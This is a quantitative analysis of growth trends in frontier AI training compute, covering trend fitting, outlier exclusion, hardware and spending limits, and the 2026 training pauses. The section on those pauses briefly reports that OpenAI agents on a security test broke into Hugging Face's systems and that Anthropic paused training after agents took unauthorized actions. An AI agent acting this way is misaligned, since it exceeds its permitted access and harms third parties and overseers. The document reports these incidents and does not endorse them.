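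A BIC difference of 20.9 corresponds to odds of about 35,000 to 1 in favour of the kink. However, neighbouring runs often come from the same developers and the same generation of chips, so their deviations from the trend are unlikely to be independent. The published scores imply a sample of 96 models. If those contained only as much information as 48 independent ones, the difference would shrink to about 6 points, or odds of less than 20 to 1. A slowdown is still the better description, but adding the kink reduces the cross-validation error only from 0.53 to 0.51.

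Epoch AI repeated the comparison for every top-N series from the top 5 to the top 20, and the discontinuous line had a lower BIC than the simple one in every bootstrap sample. The AlphaGo systems were probably still in the data, since the BIC difference for the top 10 in this check was −39.6, close to the earlier result with those systems and about twice the result without them.

The size of the slowdown depends on whether the fitted line is allowed to jump. With the two AlphaGo systems included, the study's text reports a recent growth rate of 3.3x, which comes from the kinked line. The discontinuous line has the lowest BIC, 6 points below the kinked line's, and gives 4.4x. Without the two systems, the curve with the lowest BIC gives 4.2x. Excluding them therefore makes little difference to the estimate unless the line has to be connected, in which case it matters a great deal.

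The choice between a kinked and a discontinuous line also affects the estimate for the top 10 language models, whose training compute grew more slowly after about mid-2020. The kinked line gives 5.0x a year, the figure Epoch AI reports, while the discontinuous line gives 6.7x. The discontinuous line's BIC is lower by 0.6, which is too little to choose between them.

Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that early deep learning experiments used only a small share of the available hardware, so developers could scale up training quickly by using more existing chips. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to build.

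### AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind published AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero in 2017. According to Epoch AI's survey of large-scale models, they were the first systems trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, over ten times as much as any earlier model. Language models reached that scale two years later, and no game-playing model has done so since 2021.

AlphaGo Zero was an outlier that distorted estimates of compute growth in both directions. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* measured a 300,000-fold rise in training compute between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero. Its trend doubled every 3.4 months, or grew 11.5x a year, which was too steep because it ended on the outlier. At that rate, the largest run would have used nearly 600 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero by May 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much, according to an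 analysis by Alex Lyzhov described in Epoch AI's three-eras paper. Lyzhov concluded that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years, but this comparison understated growth because it started from AlphaGo Zero.

Lohn and Musser (2022) concluded in *AI and Compute* that the rate OpenAI had measured could not last long. AlphaGo Zero's cost is one reason to think it was exceptional. The three-eras paper cites rough estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3.

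#### Whether the exclusion was justified

Epoch AI left the systems out because they distorted the trend and relied on simulated games. The first reason is weak on its own, since an analyst could use it to remove any run that did not fit the trend. The second is better, but Epoch AI did not apply it consistently. The study kept DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played StarCraft, and OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, though both also learned from simulated games. They were among the largest runs of 2019, at 1.1×10^23 and 6.7×10^22 FLOP.

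The exclusion also looks convenient, because the kinked line's growth rate falls within the study's recommended range of 4x to 5x a year only when the two AlphaGo systems are left out. But Epoch AI published the results both ways, and the discontinuous line's rate is within the range even with them included.

Removing a run from a ranked series can also let smaller models enter. The published scores imply 91 models in the top-10 series with the AlphaGo systems and 96 without them, so removing those two models let in seven others. The three-eras paper shows the same effect among models that set a record between 2016 and 2022, with seven models when the AlphaGo systems are included and nine when they are excluded. The share of variation that the trend line explained rose from 66 to 93 percent, partly because the line was fitted to different models.

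Whether a model is an outlier may even depend on how an analyst counts its compute. Epoch AI's later model-by-model table, which runs to September 2025, lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5×10^20 FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4×10^20, hundreds of times less than before, and Epoch AI doesn't explain the change there. The new figures roughly match the compute needed to update the networks, excluding the simulated games. Epoch AI's data on training clusters similarly lists AlphaZero, DeepMind's next system, at 1.1×10^20 FLOP on 5,064 processors. That is only a few minutes' work for each processor, so the total probably leaves out most of their computation.

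On the lower figures, AlphaGo Zero would have ranked fifth among the models in the table when it was published, and AlphaGo Master tenth. Neither would be an outlier, so neither would need to be excluded. An analyst who repeats the 2024 study should first decide whether to count generated training data, then apply that decision to every model.

### Earlier evidence of a slowdown

The three-eras paper, published in 2022, divided 121 models into three trends. Training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. In late 2015, a separate group of large-scale models appeared, two to three orders of magnitude above the existing trend, with a doubling time of about 10 months. In this account, some companies made a large jump in spending and then increased it more slowly from there, and there was no single break in 2018.

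To pick out the large-scale models, the authors measured how far each model was above the average for models published at around the same time. If s is the standard deviation of log compute among those models, then

Z = (log compute of the model − average log compute) ÷ s

A model counted as large-scale if Z was at least 0.76. The paper acknowledges that the models were first chosen by eye and that the threshold was then set to reproduce that choice. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 and 0.54 changed the doubling time only from 10.3 months to 10.7 and 11.6 months, respectively.

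That stability does not show that large-scale models were a distinct group. In an ordinary bell curve, 22 percent of values are more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average. The paper's rule selected 20 of 83 models since 2016, or 24 percent, which is about what one would expect from a single group with normal scatter. The paper described the distinction as uncertain and said that the slower growth might be noise. It also listed possible causes of the slower growth, including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of running large clusters, limited budgets and models that companies had kept secret.

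Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, found stronger evidence of a slowdown. He kept only models that used at least 10 percent of the previous record holder's compute. A kinked line fitted them much better than a straight one, with a BIC difference of 32.

Lohn's rule is sensitive to outliers because one very large run raises the threshold for every later model. If his data included AlphaGo Zero at about 2×10^23 FLOP, a later model needed at least 2×10^22 FLOP to qualify. In Epoch AI's later table, no model reached that level until September 2019, so his sample would have had a gap of almost two years right after the outlier. That gap could create a kink in the trend or exaggerate a real one.

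Lohn also pointed to the growing time between OpenAI's GPT models, which went from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. The table shows that each new model used 68 to 163 times as much compute as the last, so the longer gaps did mean slower annual growth. But GPT-1 was far below the frontier in 2018, and much of the early growth was catching up to it. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, compute grew 4.5x a year, close to the frontier trend.

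These studies agree that frontier growth slowed after about 2017, but they all used versions of the same database, so an error in an important early estimate would affect all of them.

### Gemini Ultra and the forecast from GPT-3

Google's Gemini Ultra, at an estimated 5×10^25 FLOP, was among the largest known models at the time of Epoch AI's 2024 study. To test whether it marked an acceleration at Google DeepMind, Epoch AI fitted the same curves to the company's top models. The discontinuous line fit better than the simple one by BIC, which was 33.7 points lower, but its cross-validation error was higher, at 1.50 against 1.37. Depending on the curve, recent growth was slower or slightly faster than the long-run rate of 4.9x. Epoch AI kept the simple trend and found no decisive evidence of an acceleration.

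The test could not have detected a change that began with Gemini Ultra, because the model came out in December 2023, the data ended in May 2024, and the test required at least ten models on each side of a break. The best break date was January 2018. The study does establish that Gemini Ultra's size was compatible with Google DeepMind's earlier growth.

The forecast from GPT-3 supports the same reading. Growth of 4x a year gives 1×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4's release date and 4×10^25 for Gemini Ultra's, both slightly too low, while growth of 5x a year overestimates the compute of both models. Training compute actually grew 4.5x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 4.2x a year from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra.

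Epoch AI already knew the size of both models when it estimated the growth rate, so this was not a true forecast. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at the rates of 3.2x and 6.9x per year that the data showed in June 2020 would have given 8×10^24 to 7×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 2×10^25 to 3×10^26 FLOP for Gemini Ultra. Both models fall within these ranges, but the top of the range for Gemini Ultra is 15 times the bottom.

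Recent data alone would have been even less informative. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4x a year, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5x to 11.8x. Over two years, the low end would multiply compute by about 2 and the high end by about 140. The estimate is close to the long-run rate of 4.1x a year, but the interval is too wide to rule out a sharp slowdown or acceleration.

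Short windows give less precise estimates of the growth rate because they contain fewer runs and because those runs are closer together in time, so a small error in a run's height on the trend plot causes a large error in slope. If runs arrive at a steady pace, halving the window makes the standard error of the growth rate 2.8 times as large.

### Pulses, level shifts and slope changes

An analyst who suspects a particular run can add a term for it to the trend line:

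y(t) = a + b × t + c × X(t) + noise

The values of X determine what kind of change the term describes, and c measures its size:

- Pulse: X is 1 in the quarter of the run and 0 in every other quarter.
- Level shift: X is 0 before the run and 1 from then on.
- Slope change: X is 0 before the run, then 1, 2, 3 and so on.

A pulse has the same effect on the trend as deleting the run, but it also records how large the exception was. The BIC penalizes each added pulse, which discourages an analyst from removing every value that doesn't fit the trend.

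The next table shows the results of fitting each term to the invented 20-quarter series, in which true growth is 5x a year and a one-off run adds 0.8 OOM in quarter 12. The fits assume the analyst knows that something happened in that quarter.

| Added term | Estimated size | Growth per year | BIC compared with straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 4.9x | 0 |
| Pulse | +0.84 OOM | 4.8x | −5.3 |
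| Level shift | +0.74 OOM | 3.0x | −5.5 |
| Slope change | −0.01 OOM a quarter | 5.0x, then 4.7x | +3.0 |

The BIC correctly rejects a slope change, but it slightly favors the level shift over the pulse, even though the pulse is correct. The level-shift model lowers the growth rate to 3.0x and makes up the difference with the jump. Even with eight quarters of later data, the series is not enough to determine whether the jump lasted.

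Outside evidence about the growth rate would settle the choice between the pulse and the level shift. If the analyst fixed growth at 5x, for example because other developers had grown at that rate, the pulse model would have a BIC 6.7 points lower than the level-shift model.

The analyst must also disclose how they chose quarter 12. The pulse is 2.9 times its standard error, which would normally be significant. But if they picked the quarter because it stood out among 20, the ratio should be about 3.5 before the run counts as exceptional.

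### How long a change stays hidden

A jump is visible at once, even if nobody knows what kind it is. A change in the growth rate starts with almost no visible effect. If growth falls from 5x to 2.5x a year, compute drops behind the old trend by

log₁₀(5 ÷ 2.5) ÷ 4 = 0.075 OOM a quarter

Ordinary scatter has a standard deviation of 0.25 OOM, so it can easily hide a gap of less than two standard deviations, or 0.5 OOM. The new trend takes about seven quarters to fall that far behind the old one. The table gives the delay for other changes from a growth rate of 5x a year.

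| New growth per year | Gap added each quarter | Quarters to exceed 0.5 OOM |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 0.075 OOM | 7 |
| 4x | 0.024 OOM | 21 |
| 2.5x | 0.075 OOM | 7 |
| No growth | 0.175 OOM | 3 |

Even after seven quarters, a single run on the 2.5x trend has only a 54 percent chance of being more than 0.5 OOM below the old trend. Fitting a slope change to all the quarters makes better use of the data, but it requires estimating the old trend as well. With 20 quarters before the change and a known break date, the estimated change is about 2.2 times its standard error after seven quarters, and the chance of detecting it reaches roughly 80 percent after nine. By the seventh quarter, a forecast from the old trend is already 3.4 times too high.

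Delays in releasing models and estimating their compute add to this. The slowdown around 2018 took even longer to establish. The three-eras paper said in 2022 that the slowdown might be noise, and Epoch AI did not report strong evidence for it until 2024.

### A rule for one-off runs

An analyst can find out sooner whether a jump in training compute is a one-off by checking whether other developers match it. The deadline for matching it is hard to choose, because steady growth will eventually produce runs as large as any record.

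Suppose that a record is d OOM above the trend and that the trend rises by b OOM a year. It will catch up with the record after d ÷ b years. If the record began a level shift, later runs should follow a second line, d above the old trend and rising at the same rate. After t years, a new run the same size as the record is d − b × t above the old trend and b × t below the shifted one. These distances are equal when

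t = d ÷ (2 × b)

A matching run before this date is closer to the shifted line and supports a level shift, while one after it is closer to the old trend. The deadline therefore falls halfway through the time the old trend needs to catch up.

The hypothetical January record of 5×10^26 FLOP was five times the trend. The trend grows 5x a year, so it would reach the record's size in a year, and the deadline is therefore six months. The table shows how strongly a run of exactly the record's size would favour a level shift over a one-off, assuming a standard deviation of 0.25.

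| Time after the record | Odds of a level shift to a one-off |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 50 to 1 |
| 3 months | 7 to 1 |
| 6 months | Even |
| 9 months | 1 to 7 |
| 12 months | 1 to 50 |

A practical rule follows:

1. If the record is less than two standard deviations above the trend, treat it as ordinary scatter.
2. If a run from another developer reaches the record's size before the deadline, treat the jump as lasting for now.
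3. If other developers release at least two frontier runs before the deadline and none matches the record, treat it as a one-off.
4. If there are fewer than two such runs, wait for more and check whether they are closer to the old trend or to the shifted one.

In the example, a single run on the old trend would have about a 2 percent chance of matching the record after three months. With ten such runs at that point, the chance that at least one would match is about 17 percent, so an analyst should require two matches when there are many releases. If the level shift were real, two runs after three months would both fall short about 6 percent of the time. The rule cannot distinguish a level shift from faster growth. It also requires a reliable compute estimate for the record, because a run known only from rumours could already be on the trend.

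The match has to come from another developer because runs by the same team may belong to one project. AlphaGo Zero was larger than AlphaGo Master, so counting DeepMind's own runs would have confirmed AlphaGo Master as the start of a lasting shift.

On the older figures, the rule classifies AlphaGo Zero as a one-off. The largest earlier model in Epoch AI's later table is Google's translation system GNMT, from September 2016, at 6.6×10^21 FLOP. A trend growing 5x a year from GNMT would have reached about 3.6×10^22 by October 2017. AlphaGo Zero, at 2×10^23, was between five and six times as large. No other developer had released a frontier run by the deadline of late April 2018. The largest in the next few months was a Facebook image model at 8.7×10^21, less than a twentieth of AlphaGo Zero's size. No other developer matched AlphaGo Zero until GPT-3, which came 31 months after AlphaGo Zero was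 published and well after the trend should have reached that level. This is a better reason to exclude AlphaGo Zero than its effect on the slope, although the rule would have been more convincing if someone had written it down in 2017.

GPT-3 shows why the rule begins with the size of the jump. No model in the table exceeded it until AI21 Labs released Jurassic-1-Jumbo in August 2021, more than 14 months later. But GPT-3 was only about 1.6 times as large as predicted by a 5x trend from Google's Meena chatbot, released four months earlier. Excluding it because of the long gap that followed would have removed a normal point from the trend.

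## Judging growth since 2025, when the largest runs are rarely disclosed

The largest training run with a published estimate is still xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI still listed it as the record in September 2026. Since Grok 4, developers have released many closed models, keeping the weights and most training details private, and nobody appears to have published a compute estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026. The published record has now stood for 17 months. There is a precedent for a gap of this length, since GPT-3 held the record for more than 14 months, but developers published more about their runs then.

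Growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 would put the largest run at about 5×10^27 FLOP by December 2026. The 4x and 6x ends of Epoch AI's interval would give 3.6×10^27 and 6.3×10^27. The choice of starting point matters more than the choice of growth rate within that interval. The table includes Grok 3, which Epoch AI identifies as the first model above 10^26 FLOP. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts Grok 3 at around 4×10^26 FLOP.

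| Starting point | Estimated compute | Forecast for December 2026 at 5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3×10^23 | 1.2×10^28 |
| Grok 3, February 2025 | 4×10^26 | 7.7×10^27 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5×10^26 | 4.9×10^27 |

The forecasts get lower further down the table because both Grok models used somewhat less compute than a 5x-a-year trend from GPT-3 would predict. Growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 averaged 4.2x a year. The compute estimates for the Grok models are also uncertain. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, some observers think xAI may have completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, while other estimates are closer to 10^26.

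If the frontier had stayed at 5×10^26 FLOP, it would now be an order of magnitude (OOM) below the forecast that starts from Grok 4. With the invented series' scatter of 0.25 OOM, that gap is more than three standard errors for a forecast from a fitted trend line, but only 1.5 for one from a random walk. An analyst who uses the random walk, the safer default for a short series, could not rule out that growth had stopped for a while.

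### Slower growth, missing data or a temporary dip

The flat record has three plausible explanations. Growth may have slowed, it may have continued in runs that nobody outside the companies can measure, or it may have dipped because developers temporarily held back from larger runs and are about to resume. The table shows what each would mean for the largest run, assuming growth of 2.5x a year for the slowdown and no growth until December 2026 for the dip.

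| Explanation | December 2026 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower growth | 1.8×10^27 | 4.6×10^27 |
| Missing data | 4.9×10^27 | 2.4×10^28 |
| Dip, after which growth returns to 5x | 5×10^26 | 2.5×10^27 |
| Dip, after which compute returns to the old trend line | 5×10^26 | 2.4×10^28 |

The last two rows are easy to confuse because people call both a return to trend. If only the growth rate recovers, compute stays permanently at a tenth of the old trend line, so the episode is a downward level shift. To return to the old line within a year, the largest run would have to grow 49-fold.

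The best evidence for a dip is OpenAI's GPT-5. Each earlier GPT generation used around 100 times as much training compute as the last, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the fall to a change in which stage of training benefited most from extra compute. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. In about September 2024, developers found ways to train models to reason at length before answering, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. By a rough estimate, a developer could cut pre-training compute tenfold and get the same performance.

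OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 instead of a smaller model. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long, given that competitors were already ahead in coding. Post-training needs many experiments and specially designed tasks, and both take more time and money with a larger model.

Chips were another constraint. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. At 40 percent utilisation in the 16-bit format, 200,000 H100s would take almost five months to finish such a run. OpenAI also needed its chips to serve customers and run experiments.

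This explanation implies that the dip should end. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase reasoning post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1 percent of pre-training compute matches it after eight months, when total compute has only doubled. Another tenfold increase would raise the total more than fivefold in four months, which no developer could sustain. Further progress from training compute then requires larger runs. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but nobody can check the forecast without a compute estimate. Josh You expected no new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

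The GPT-5 case also shows that the most capable model may not be the largest. According to Epoch AI, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Growth of 5x a year would have meant a 56-fold increase over that period. The largest runs grew much faster than those of the leading models, but they included models such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which did not clearly beat smaller rivals. An analyst who assumes that every new leading model sets a compute record would therefore infer growth that may not have happened.

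Counting large models provides a partial check on missing data. Epoch AI extrapolated from its database and expected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. If the database lists far fewer, growth may have slowed or developers may have withheld the figures. To tell which happened, an analyst would also have to count the prominent models with no compute estimate. If there are enough of them to make up the shortfall, the low count is only weak evidence that growth slowed.

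### What made earlier runs larger

Outsiders can often learn something about the chips and money available for a training run even when the developer publishes nothing about it. Compute can grow only through faster chips, more chips, longer runs or better utilisation, so an analyst can ask whether each of these sources of growth could have continued.

Epoch AI measured the growth rates of three of these inputs among top-10 models since 2018. Each input's share of the growth is the logarithm of its median growth rate divided by the sum of the three logarithms. The ranges below run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of 500 resamples.

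| Input | Growth per year | Range | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 33% |

Utilisation may also have risen by about 1.1x a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left it out. Among the top five models, the number of chips accounted for nearly half of the growth. Starting the analysis in 2017 instead of 2018 raised the estimated growth in chip speed to 1.6x a year but changed the other results little.

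Unlike chip speed and cluster size, the length of a training run has an obvious limit, because the longer a run lasts, the more time competitors have to start one with better chips and algorithms.

#### The nine-month limit

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and must choose its chips and algorithms when the run begins. A longer run has more time to compute but has to start earlier, with worse technology. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g a year, the useful work from a run of L years is proportional to

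L × e^(−g × L)

This is largest when L = 1 ÷ g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3x a year, in the sense that the same result needs a third of the compute, and that chips deliver 1.35x more computation per dollar each year. So

g = ln(3) + ln(1.35) = 1.40

and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The uncertainty in the two rates gives an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Training time for the five largest language models at each date has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, based on 38 models. On that trend it would reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. So the limit may already have started to slow growth, or may not do so until the end of the decade.

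The limit is also soft. By the same formula, a run of six months or a year does about 94 percent as much useful work as one of 8.6 months. A developer gains little by extending a run from six months to nine, so run length may stop growing before the limit. A developer who trained for a year would still report more FLOP, because a compute total, unlike the formula, does not discount operations for using old technology.

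Epoch AI assumes that developers can add new chips during a run. If they could not, growing budgets would be another reason to wait before starting one. According to Epoch AI, training costs rise about 3.5x a year, and including that rate in g would shorten the best run to four and a half months.

If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth of 5x a year would fall to about 3.6x. Compute would fall behind the earlier trend by only 0.037 orders of magnitude a quarter, and the gap would take 14 quarters to exceed two standard deviations of the usual scatter. A slowdown that began in May 2027 might therefore not be visible in compute estimates until late 2030, though it could show up much sooner in published training times. Developers could also offset the slowdown by using more chips, if they can get them.

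### Chips and the companies that use them

Epoch AI measures new supply as the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. It grew about 6x in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Training compute grew faster on its long-run trend, at about 5x a year.

Sales count only the chips added each year, though, and a training run draws on the stock of all chips in use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world stock tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s sold. Sales that year must therefore have been twice the stock at the start of the year. If sales then grow 2.5x a year and no chips retire, the stock grows 2.7x in 2026 and 2.6x in 2027, slowly approaching 2.5x a year. For Nvidia chips alone, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data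 Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) gives a doubling time of 10 months, or 2.3x a year.

Some developers' compute has grown faster than the world's total. OpenAI is the only one to have published its total power capacity over time, with 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew faster than its power capacity, about 17-fold in those two years or 4x a year, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The table shows the explorer's estimates for five developers at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents. The last column shows how long each would need for a training run of 5×10^27 FLOP if it used all its chips at 40 percent utilisation in the 16-bit format.

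| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Time for 5×10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 12 weeks |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 13 weeks |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 18 weeks |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 21 weeks |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 34 weeks |

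SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had the least compute of the five developers but the largest known run, so a developer's total compute is a poor guide to the size of its biggest model.

No company would stop everything else for a three-month training run, but capacity kept growing in 2026. Epoch AI expected computing capacity at OpenAI and Anthropic to grow roughly 4x for another year. By November, Epoch AI estimated that SpaceXAI's largest data centre, Colossus 2, had 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 5×10^27 FLOP in 14 weeks or about 1.3×10^28 FLOP in 8.6 months. The larger figure is a generous upper limit for a 16-bit training run at a single site whose model was released by December, because Colossus 2 was smaller earlier in the year and SpaceXAI rents part of it to Anthropic.

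Hardware therefore doesn't rule out continued 5x growth in undisclosed runs, but it makes a full one-year recovery from a dip unlikely. If a developer's compute grew 4x while its largest run grew 49x, the run's share of that compute would have to rise about 12x.

#### How much compute goes into the final run

Developers spend most of their research compute on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of final training runs for released models with total R&D compute spending at three companies. Final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public.

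They estimated the cost of the final runs by dividing each model's FLOP by the chips' effective speed and multiplying the resulting chip-hours by a rental price. They used a range of utilisation rates and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, and matched spending to models released one quarter later. The estimates are very uncertain, and excluding one family of video models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12 percent. The shares are of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations because experiments use chips less efficiently.

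OpenAI's research budget grew more slowly than its total compute. Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose 1.8x, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If each dollar bought 49 percent more computation, research compute grew about 2.7x. Serving customers took up much of the rest, reaching about half of OpenAI's compute by 2025. If final runs kept the same share of research compute, their combined compute also grew about 2.7x, which supports the slower-growth explanation.

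Spending plans for 2026 are more compatible with the old trend. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $500 million. With costs rising 3.5x a year, a run on the 5x trend in December 2026 would cost about $3 billion. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half went to research and 9.6 percent of that half to final runs, the budget for all final runs would be $2.4 billion. OpenAI could therefore afford the $3 billion run only by giving final runs a larger share.

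Together, the inputs suggest that a hardware shortage is unlikely to have stopped growth completely, but the growth rate remains uncertain. The largest run in December 2026 is probably between Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP and about 5×10^27 FLOP, and reporting only one of those figures means choosing an explanation without evidence. A state-space model should treat training compute for closed models as missing values, with those limits noted. Repeating Grok 4's figure every quarter would wrongly record the lack of disclosure as zero growth.

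### How long training can outgrow supply

If training compute grows 5x a year and chip supply 2.5x, the largest run needs twice as much computing power relative to supply each year. This can continue only while runs become longer, leading developers acquire a larger share of the world's chips, or final runs take a larger share of each developer's compute. The number of years it can continue is

years = ln(room left) ÷ ln(training growth ÷ supply growth)

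where the room left is the factor by which these changes could still increase the largest run.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, their compute quadruples every year while the world's total triples, so their combined share rises from 20 percent to about 80 percent within five years. This scenario is the table's upper limit, with each company's share growing from 10 to 40 percent. The other figures come from the trend in run length and from Denain and Wu, with MiniMax's share as an assumed limit for final runs.

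| Source of room from the start of 2026 | Starting value | Assumed limit | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer runs | 5.5 months | 8.6 months | 1.6x |
| One leader's share of world compute | 10% | 40% | 4x |
| Final runs' share of research spending | 9.6% | 22.6% | 2.4x |
| All three | | | 15x |

If training compute grows 5x a year and supply grows 2.5x, the room for growth halves each year. A factor of 15 is almost four doublings, so 5x growth could continue for almost four years, until late 2029. If final runs kept their current share, the room would be 6.3x and last about 2.7 years, until the second half of 2028. If supply grew 3x a year, these periods would lengthen to 5.3 and 3.6 years.

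These estimates are probably too long because they assume that no other use of compute grows to take up the available capacity and that other chip buyers give up some of their share. Serving customers already takes about half of OpenAI's capacity. Even so, chip supply alone is unlikely to explain a sharp slowdown in 2025 or 2026.

Once the largest training runs can't take a larger share of the available compute, they can grow no faster than the supply. Epoch AI calculates that 4x annual growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending each year, from a level that could reach $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, the growth rate would fall by the end of the decade, even if every developer still wanted larger runs.

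### A national project as a one-off

A government could bring forward several years of growth with a single project. Berg and Ho estimated that the United States could complete a training run of up to 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 if it combined private computing resources and spent as large a share of national income as it did on the Apollo space programme. That is about 500 times the compute used to train Grok 3 and 10,000 times that used for GPT-4. They did not predict that such a project would happen.

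The estimate starts from spending of $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 percent going to chips. An H100 delivers about 2.2×10^10 operations per second per dollar, and this figure rises 1.3x a year with newer chips. A 100-day run at 40 percent utilisation, in an 8-bit format that doubles the chips' speed, would then perform 1.2×10^29 FLOP.

Berg and Ho checked this by extrapolating Nvidia's sales. They found the project could gather the equivalent of 27 million H100s, which they calculated would perform around 3×10^29 FLOP in 100 days. The total is closer to 1.8×10^29 FLOP with the utilisation and number format from the first calculation. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average demand. Berg and Ho thought that was possible because energy companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027.

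Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* found that developers could probably reach 2×10^29 FLOP by 2030 without a national project, and that power would likely be the first constraint. Berg and Ho therefore describe the project as an acceleration of about two years. A run of that size at the end of 2027 would use 7.4 times the compute projected by 5x annual growth from Grok 4, putting it 15 months ahead of that trend. Berg and Ho also caution that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply, and that developers normally need time for smaller test runs before such a large increase.

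A run is usually judged a one-off if no other developer matches the record before a deadline, in this case mid-August 2028. That test would not work here, because a project that had taken over most of the country's AI chips would leave few competitors able to match it. Their failure to do so would not show that the jump was temporary.

An analyst would have to look at the project's own spending and next runs. The project could repeat a 100-day run three times a year on the same chips, which would show that the higher level of compute had lasted but not that compute was still growing. Continued growth of 5x a year would require 10^30 FLOP by the end of 2028, which a flat budget could not pay for. After three years of equal spending, with chips improving 1.3x a year, a fourth year would add 55 percent to total computing power and a fifth would add 46 percent. The project would fall back to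 the old 5x trend line in about 20 months if its compute grew at that rate of roughly 1.5x a year.

Flat or falling chip orders would be the earliest sign that the growth was not sustained, and would appear well before the next model. A clearer sign would be if the government returned the chips to separate companies. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidating the chips alone would make the largest project four to five times as big, so undoing it could shrink the next run by a similar factor.

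### The training pauses of 2026

Developers also slowed some training in 2026 and announced their reasons, which a compute series rarely includes. In July, OpenAI agents working on a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

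Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer after two incidents of its own. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that the company also moved pre-training researchers to security and safeguards.

A later delay affected pre-training directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident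 had caused it.

Outsiders cannot check these dates, but the existence of the delay is more certain than its length. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. It also notes that the company's October share prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month, and that a false statement there would carry legal risk.

#### Coding a delay

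An analyst can include a known delay in the trend line by subtracting it from the date:

y(t) = a + b × (t − D(t)) + noise

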